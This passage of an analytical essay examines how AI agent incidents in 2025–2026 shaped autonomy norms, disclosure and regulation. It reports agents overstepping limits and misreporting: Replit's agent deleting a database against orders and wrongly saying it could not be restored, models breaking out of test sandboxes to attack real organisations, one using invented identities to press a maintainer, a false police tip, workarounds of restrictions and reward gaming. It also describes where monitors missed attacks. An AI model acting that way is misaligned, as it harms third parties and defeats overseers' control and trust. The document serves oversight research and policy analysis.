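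Optional modes, such as the bypass modes in GitHub Copilot and Cursor, are a poor guide to what a supplier considers normal. Evidence of a norm would be stronger if other suppliers made automatic review their default and customers asked for an explanation when a supplier did not. In September, OpenAI still advised users to start with a setting that asks for their approval.

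## 2025 to December 2026: how companies handle incidents

When an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, the way the people responsible for it react can set a norm, just as default permissions can. They decide whether the event counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon, who was at fault, and whether to reduce the agent's autonomy. If a company withdraws a permission after a mistake, its staff and customers come to see the permission as improper, but if it repairs the damage and leaves the permission in place, they learn to accept occasional damage as a normal part of using agents.

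### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote the best-known account of how organisations come to tolerate warning signs. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had leaked through. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged these rings.

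Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Their decisions repeated the same sequence:

1. A booster came back with a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring, that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers officially recorded the increased risk.
3. They reviewed the evidence, including how much damage the joint could survive.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
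5. The shuttle flew again, and its safe return seemed to confirm the decision.

Each acceptance became the starting point for the next review, so by 1985 engineers expected damage that had surprised them in 1981. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in unusually cold weather. By then, they had to explain why a risk NASA had accepted many times was suddenly too great.

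Vaughan's account fits AI agents imperfectly. NASA's engineers started from a written expectation that the rings would not erode, whereas AI companies had few written standards for agents, so it is often unclear what an agent's conduct deviated from. Shuttles had flown only 24 times before the disaster, while agents take millions of actions and their suppliers can change a product within days. Vaughan also knew that the risk NASA accepted had ended in disaster. An AI company that accepts a series of small incidents may be drifting towards one, or it may have judged correctly that the risk is small. Evidence of normalisation has to include a warning that an organisation reviewed, accepted and then treated as its baseline.

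### The incidents

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to stop changing code, but it deleted his live database and told him he could not restore the old version. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data manually.

The cases of summer 2026 were more serious, and most arose in tests of how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators run these tests with some safety filters off to measure what a model can do without them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real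 organisations' systems. The models' instructions had presented each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, the connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs and 17 of the actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

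In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. One form went to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

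OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, as Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

### What counted as an incident

Lemkin complained publicly before Replit had classified the incident, and the chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, listed the case partly because of permanent data loss. But Lemkin had recovered the data, so the entry overstated the severity.

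In the 2026 cases, the organisations running the agents decided what to count. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that had internet access. In August, while gathering records for the evaluator METR, it found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model did) and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic reported no other cases "of similar or worse severity".

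That threshold leaves out events like the false tip. Anthropic considered its October cases much less severe than the break-ins and described their real-world impact as minimal. The police took the tip more seriously, and their statement referred to the victims, grieving families and investigators in unsolved cases. Anthropic was assessing the danger from its models, while the police were defending the integrity of their investigations. The police did not know there was a problem until Anthropic contacted them.

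OpenAI made similar decisions about a model it had trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused internal access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI later replayed some of these situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions.

OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be low-severity. In one, the model opened a second Codex session in bypass mode, although the job did not require it. People who consider bypass mode an everyday convenience will probably agree with that rating, but those who consider permissions a boundary may not, because an agent started a session without the usual checks. Normalisation could begin when reviewers accept a recorded departure as minor, though one example cannot show that it has.

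### Who heard, and how soon

| Case | When it happened | When the organisation knew | When it told those affected | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July | Before 4 August | 4 August |
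| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

The table omits Replit because the customer discovered the damage and announced it himself. In the 2026 cases, the people affected depended much more on whoever ran the agent to tell them what had happened. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report by the time the report came out, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

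Anthropic and AISI published within about a week of identifying the break-ins and attacks of July. The longer delays came before discovery; Anthropic's fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. A disclosure deadline that starts at discovery would therefore do little to help victims of a company that seldom checks its records, and could even reward the company for not checking them.

AISI detected its incident quickly, but partly by luck. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test. Such monitoring might have blocked the behaviour earlier.

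The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days. CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* that Anthropic contacted them two days before it published its report. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so the delay probably did not affect an investigation. The police still complained that the company had not informed them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*), and called the delay in detecting and disclosing the tip "unacceptable" (The Business Times).

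### Where the blame went

Masad accepted responsibility on Replit's behalf. According to NDTV, he offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate what had gone wrong. Lemkin acknowledged that every tool has flaws, but The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use this one in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

Anthropic described its July review as consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering practice in which reviewers look for weaknesses in a system instead of someone to punish. The inquiry into the Kabul drone strike had a similar result. Anthropic promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although the open connection came from a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had supplied the test environment. It also judged the failure to be more an operational error than a fault in the models, because their assumption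 that the real systems were simulated was arguably reasonable.

By 9 September, Anthropic had revised its view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its original run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had been wrong to rely on Claude's stated beliefs.

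Accounts of the UK incident changed in the same direction. In August, AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, it had misconfigured the task, so the task appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution. It had also not told the agents to avoid using the open internet against real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic calling for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely.

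On 23 October both organisations published closer analyses that gave more weight to the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also identified the scenario as a test more often, so it is unclear how much they had improved.

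The remedy depends on the explanation. If the test environment was at fault, repairing it may be enough, and the same model can keep its autonomy elsewhere. But a fault in the model can recur in other settings. Anthropic thought this behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and that its products had extra protection. It estimated that the cyber filters on a released model would have blocked all three of the July cases, and that auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two.

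Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning made the environment look simulated. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't have this weakness because Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it, but it would still have missed one attack in three.

### Earlier warnings

AISI's explanation comes close to describing normalisation. Its cyber tests had allowed open internet access as standard, and evaluators commonly ran such tests with access and without filters. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". As at NASA, a risk accepted earlier had become the baseline. But NASA's engineers reviewed the damage after each troubling flight, while AISI, by its own account, reviewed the risk too late.

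Anthropic's record matches more of Vaughan's sequence. Before the break-ins, the company had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Despite these warning signs, it judged the models fit to release and did not foresee how serious the consequences could be.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. These environments could reward a model for cheating, which Anthropic suspects contributed to the incidents. But the company acted on some warnings before any incident became public. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10%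 of the environments, which it reinstated only after repairs. These actions suggest that its engineers had not fully normalised the problem.

### Whether autonomy fell

Organisations might reduce agents' autonomy after each incident and not restore it once the alarm has passed. Alternatively, they might fix only the weakness that the incident exposed, while autonomy continues to rise elsewhere.

Replit's response fits the idea of local repair. Masad announced automatic separation between test and live databases, better ways to restore data, and an optional planning mode in which users could discuss a project without risking its code. These changes reduced the harm an agent could do by mistake, but none of them required a person to approve more of the agent's ordinary work.

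The strongest evidence for a ratchet comes from testing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By the end of August it had restarted them, but expected cyber tests to run without internet access by default, internally and at outside organisations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic cut internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

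OpenAI's pauses also ended, but some restrictions remained. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that many jobs would stay paused until the company had moved them to more secure environments. The paused jobs included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that its most advanced training now had no live internet access. It had also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

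Product defaults moved the other way during the same months.

| 2026 | Testing and training | Products |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause; Anthropic makes no internet access the default for cyber tests | Claude Code starts in auto mode on three plans; OpenAI retires a Codex policy of asking before any command that alters something |
| September | OpenAI pauses again | Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan |
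| October | Anthropic suspends live internet access in all internal evaluations | Anthropic announces auto mode as the default in most of its Claude apps |
| November | OpenAI reports that its most advanced training has no live internet access | Claude Code turns on plug-ins that Claude writes in auto or bypass mode without asking the user |

Anthropic said it treated the two settings differently because cyber evaluators use models with reduced safeguards, push them to get around obstacles and repeat the tests thousands of times. Its new conditions for outside testers therefore explicitly did not apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards. Auto mode also doesn't necessarily make a product more dangerous, since Anthropic's tests suggest that it blocks obviously harmful commands more often than users do. But the products did loosen in the narrower sense that they let agents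 do more without a person's approval.

Anthropic's reason is convincing for cyberattacks but weaker for the false tip. Filling in a web form is an ordinary task for a browser agent, and filters for malicious code are not designed to catch a false statement to the police. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and began changing Claude's training to reduce this. Thirteen days after publishing the report, Anthropic announced the new default for its Claude apps.

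Even where limits became stricter, the companies mostly did not bring back human approval of individual actions. Anthropic introduced an automatic monitor that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, classifiers pass suspicious activity to AI investigators, which examine the record and can alert staff. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then had to stop the run unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so a suspicious run could continue for about an hour.

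By November, OpenAI could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, not counting the time people need to decide. In these arrangements, a person has logs to read and an emergency off-switch, much like the observer in Feng and colleagues' scale. Anthropic's break-ins had occurred in runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, so approving each step would have been tedious and perhaps no more reliable than the permission prompts in Claude Code.

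The evidence therefore suggests that companies tend to fix the specific problem an incident exposes, though these fixes have gradually covered more of their testing and training. In response to incidents, companies have restricted where agents can act more than how freely they act within those limits. Autonomy in products might have risen even faster without the incidents. The sample is small and comes mainly from organisations willing to publish their failures.

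### Toward a standard for disclosure

The summer's disclosures are unusually clear evidence of copying. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It praised OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other laboratories to review their own tests. AISI also began auditing its past evaluations, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

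Anthropic and AISI both treated disclosure as the right thing to do, not only as damage control. AISI wrote that it was publishing so others could learn from its experience. Anthropic told affected organisations before publishing its July report, and AISI contacted GitHub, where the agents had been active, before publishing its own. Both asked METR for an outside review. Anthropic's agreement initially gave METR eight weeks and access to staff, who could share confidential information. A small group of organisations therefore seems to have accepted that it should disclose serious break-ins, investigate them and let an outsider check the findings.

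Companies have not settled how serious an incident must be to report, how soon to report it or how much to reveal. OpenAI named Hugging Face, while Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In September, Anthropic promised clear criteria for what it would report and when, which implies that it had been deciding case by case. The Record noted that the disclosures had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards across the industry. Publishing can also have legal consequences, as the European Commission's planned investigations of both companies show. It is not yet clear whether companies will keep disclosing incidents when doing so harms them.

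There is less evidence of what the affected parties accept. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, then helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July report worked with Anthropic to repair the damage. Organisations that cooperate after an intrusion might not have agreed to the risk beforehand, and those that ask for anonymity may do so out of embarrassment or security concerns as easily as acceptance.

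The Philadelphia police said publicly that they wanted technology companies to take "all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Faster disclosure would not meet that demand, which is for prevention. Outsiders also helped prevent harm in these cases. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on people's vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

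## 2024 to December 2026: formal rules meet existing practice

The European Union adopted the AI Act, the first broad law on AI, in 2024, before Claude Code, Codex or Operator existed. The Act has no separate legal category for agents, and its rule on human oversight will not apply until December 2027. Meanwhile, suppliers have changed their defaults several times. Lawmakers, standards bodies and courts that take up agent autonomy will find working habits already in place, which they can adopt, ignore or overrule.

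### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms a safety component of a medical device. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
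- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Nothing in the list requires a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

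Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law postponed it. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay was meant to give businesses more time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which were still unfinished.

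Most of the agents whose defaults changed in 2026 will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the laws they trigger. An agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, while a coding agent mainly faces transparency duties and, if its code goes into products, cybersecurity rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft Commission guidelines would extend the high-risk category to linked agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A company could not then avoid the rule by splitting a hiring decision among several agents.

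An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), already limits some agents. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An employer that lets an agent reject applicants with no human involvement may break this rule, unless an exception applies. Unlike a permission prompt, which mainly protects the person using the agent, the rule protects the person affected by the decision.

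Scholars disagree about how well Article 14 suits agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that it naively assumes people can follow what an agent does in real time and can halt or reverse it. A stop button would not restore the branches deleted from a shared server. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a company could comply with Article 14 on paper by having a person review everything an agent does, without achieving the rule's purpose. It favours pausing only before high-risk actions. Even compliance on paper is doubtful, because the article specifically mentions over-reliance, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything out of habit is clearly over-relying on the agent.

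*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes adding oversight that people design before the agent starts work, because oversight that reacts to the agent's actions has structural limits. Wood takes a similar position on weapons. The proposal would also make suppliers responsible for much of the oversight, because they design the agent.

A second AI model that reviews an agent's actions cannot be the overseer under Article 14, which requires oversight by "natural persons". A person who watches the logs and can stop the agent might qualify, with the model as an extra filter, but a regulator would still have to decide whether that person's oversight was effective. A high-risk system could therefore need more human involvement than the default now common in coding.

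### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most agents, took effect sooner. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, documents and access to models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company employees.

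Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among these risks and mentions AI "acting outside human control". A model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it belongs in this stricter category, according to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026).

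These powers apply mainly to the model inside the agent, not to its deployment. Under these rules, a model counts as the same model whether it runs with manual approval, automatic review or bypass mode, although a person sees a very different share of its actions in each. A provider has to consider agentic use when it assesses risk, which could lead it to choose safer defaults, but the rules do not set those defaults.

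The Commission's first enforcement test concerns the break-ins during company testing in the summer. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

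According to Bloomberg's sources, by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

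The companies may have a defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers argued in October that this exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources described a different theory, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The wording supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so the answer may differ between models. Apollo Research, which later tested auto mode for Anthropic, has argued that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. That argument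 would apply more easily to an agent doing ordinary work for staff than to one in a security test.

The Commission has the better argument where a company tests a model it already sells, because the duty to manage that model's risks has begun. Its case is weaker for an unreleased research model. The investigations concern how companies contain models during testing, so even a ruling against both companies could leave the permission modes in Claude Code and Codex unchanged.

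### Guidance and bills outside Europe

Singapore addressed permission settings more directly in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, and to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. It also warns about automation bias, which can make human approval an inadequate safeguard.

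In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, shared technical protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, but it creates no legal duty. Joshi and colleagues take it as a sign that standards for agents are still being written.

American bank regulators left an even clearer gap in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued guidance on managing model risk that excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote. Joshi and colleagues note that the regulators still hold each bank responsible for governing those systems. Each bank must therefore decide for itself when its payment agent needs confirmation, a requirement that Saxena described firms relaxing step by step.

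Congress had three major proposals on advanced AI before it by 4 December 2026, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how much control they would add:

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
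| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

These provisions focus more on models and their developers than on permission settings. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could still affect defaults, because developers who must pay for damage that users didn't request have a reason to make agents ask before acting. Most of the draft act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

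### How standards bodies and courts adopt practice

Technical standards are the most direct way a common setting can become a rule without any legislator voting for it. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies are drafting detailed specifications for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Once the Commission has accepted and published a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The experts on the drafting committees, many from industry, naturally draw on methods they know to be workable. The Act encourages this, because companies must meet its high-risk requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

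The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, could therefore turn common permission settings into accepted ways of complying. Nannini and colleagues could describe only its scope, because its contents were confidential in early 2026. They report that the standards bodies had recognised agents as a distinct challenge, but they also cite the Future Society, a non-profit, which expected the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and had allowed some delayed drafts to skip a final vote. Faster drafting leaves the public less time to challenge assumptions taken from existing products.

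Private certification works in a similar way. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes a control titled "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Joshi and colleagues observe that it specifies what a company must achieve but not how. An auditor has to decide whether manual approval, a sandbox or a reviewing model is good enough, and would find it hard to reject a method that most of the market uses.

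Courts can also give practice legal weight. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Common practice in the defendant's trade is evidence of what counts as reasonable, but it is not conclusive, as an American appeals court explained in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter.

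Judge Learned Hand found that tug owners had no general custom of supplying radios; only one line did. He still held the tugs' owners liable because suitable radios were cheap and reasonably dependable. He reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful precaution, and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

Suppose an agent under automatic review deletes a client's database, and the client sues the software firm that used it. The firm could show that automatic review was the supplier's default and that most competitors relied on it. The client could answer that a sandbox would have blocked the deletion at little cost, and that Codex has one on by default, just as one tug line already carried radios. A firm that had used bypass mode on a live database would be in a worse position because it had ignored the supplier's advice.

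Defaults also weaken custom as evidence. Custom helps a court because many people with money at stake have separately judged which precautions are worthwhile. If thousands of firms use automatic review because Anthropic switched it on, their agreement may reflect a single decision by Anthropic. A careful court would ask how many of those firms had considered alternatives.

### Anthropic's advice to lawmakers

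Companies can also influence rules before anyone writes them, by telling lawmakers how people already use agents. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic advised against laws that prescribe particular kinds of oversight, "such as requiring humans to approve every action". It predicted that such requirements would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and said lawmakers should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

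Anthropic's main reason was that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. It added that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks grow longer. The argument has merit because both Anthropic's later tester study and the interviews by Salerno and colleagues found that people approved actions carelessly. A law requiring more of these prompts could produce a record of human approvals that involved little judgement.

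But the February study did not establish that what experienced users do is safe, because it did not compare the harm caused under different kinds of oversight. It also drew its strongest findings from software work, which Anthropic conceded in a footnote is "unusually amenable to supervisory oversight" because people can test and review the results before release. The company expected the shift to be slower or to take another form in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Its advice to lawmakers was not limited to software, even though this caveat matters most in medicine, law and finance.

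The advice also addresses an unusually strict rule, approval of every action, and doesn't defeat the case for requiring approval of a few. Article 14 does not require approval of every action, and Singapore's framework recommends approval only at important checkpoints. Anthropic's own data suggest that a narrower mandate would be practical. Only 0.8% of the actions in its API sample appeared irreversible, so a law requiring approval for those alone would seldom have interrupted anyone. However, someone would still have to identify them reliably, and some reversible actions, such as briefly exposing a password, can do serious damage.

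Anthropic has an obvious interest in avoiding an approval mandate, which would make long unattended tasks harder to sell. The company also collected the data, chose the measures and set the default that shaped users' behaviour. Six months later it replaced that default with automatic review, a change that a mandate might have prevented. A supplier in this position can set a default, measure how people respond, then cite their response as a reason to let suppliers choose the default.

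Given this conflict of interest, lawmakers should want evidence that outsiders can check, with results for harm as well as convenience. The conflict does not refute the advice, however, and few others could have supplied such data. Lawmakers could also require companies to publish how often people reject prompts and how often agents cause unrequested damage under each permission mode. They would then be respecting Anthropic's point that the science is young without making the company's conclusions the starting point for the law.

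### Limits fixed in advance

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face take the opposite approach in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people grow as people give systems more control. They rank systems from a model that has no effect on what a program does next to one that can write and run its own code without human constraints, and they argue that the last kind should not be developed.

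Their reasoning does not depend on how users behave. Small errors can compound into large ones when an agent has more freedom, and its fluency encourages people to trust it too much. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. A system that had always worked well before that day could still have caused a catastrophe. Usage data are weak evidence about such rare events because even a million sessions may not include one.

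Critics can reply that it is hard to say where full autonomy begins. Coding agents routinely write and run their own code, usually within a sandbox or under review, and bypass mode on an ordinary laptop removes most of those constraints. If that counts as full autonomy, a large minority of Claude Code sessions were already fully autonomous by mid-2026. If it does not, because the user can still interrupt, the prohibition may forbid very little. A ban would also give up benefits in settings where mistakes do little harm.

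The two positions are compatible on many points. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep the power to override an agent, and Anthropic wants people in a position to intervene. They disagree about the burden of proof. Anthropic thinks lawmakers need evidence before requiring a particular form of oversight, while Mitchell and colleagues would have developers stop short of full autonomy even if the earlier steps toward it had gone well. Mitchell and colleagues' approach is more persuasive where one mistake could be catastrophic, and Anthropic's for low-stakes tasks such as reformatting a file.

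### Utah and California decide first

Authorities have sometimes set an agent's autonomy before any common practice existed. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how oversight loosens:

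1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The physician moves from Feng and colleagues' approver role towards their observer role, as many Claude Code users did. But here the state agreed to the whole progression in advance, which nobody at Saxena's financial firms had done, and the person checking is a professional rather than a customer tired of prompts.

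If a serious reaction affects one patient in a thousand, though, the first 100 patients will most likely include no case. Limiting the AI to mild skin treatments probably does more for safety than the patient thresholds do. Future pilots might also copy Utah's thresholds simply because Utah used them, which would turn a cautious first guess into a default.

California had already allowed Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, but on 11 November 2026 it barred them after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

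Waymo had much better safety data than any seller of coding agents. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The cars would easily have passed a test like Anthropic's for auto mode, where being safer than the average user was enough. California acted anyway, in response to a failure that average injury rates don't capture. A car that drives around a police line is dangerous even if it seldom hits anyone. The state restricted where the cars could operate instead of putting a person back in each one, much as AI companies responded to their own incidents.

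Both states could act this way because prescribing medicine already required legal authority and driverless cars already needed permits. Companies had to ask before they started, and the authorities could withdraw permission later. A company needs no licence to change a coding agent's default. When an activity doesn't need official approval, practices have much more time to become established before anyone reviews them. Csernatoni and Pawlak make a related point about Europe, where they think the rules were built for human operators and static software.

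### When websites refuse agents

Users approve an agent's actions through permission prompts, but an agent on the web also acts on sites that other people own. For years, website owners used a file called robots.txt to list the pages they wanted automated programs to avoid. Compliance was a voluntary norm, and most programs followed it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents upset this arrangement. Some early agents ignored the file and disguised themselves. Newer ones can work through a browser in which the user is already logged in, which makes them hard to distinguish from the user.

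Sites responded with technical barriers, and developers found ways around them. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restricted automated access in their terms of service. A senior executive at X threatened to ban users who experimented with such agents. Pattison and colleagues call the result an "unstable de facto settlement", in which access depends on which side's engineers are ahead and the public has little say.

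The dispute reached court when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop from a customer's account. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation. The customer had authorised the agent, but Amazon had not. The court granted a preliminary injunction and, according to Pattison and colleagues, moved towards requiring permission from both. The injunction is provisional, so the question remains open.

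If other courts adopt that standard, an agent will need more than its user's approval to enter the logged-in parts of a site that has refused it access. Earlier American cases were more favourable to automated access when the pages were open to anyone. Neither line of cases depends on the permission mode, so approving every click gives a shopper no additional authority over Amazon's computers.

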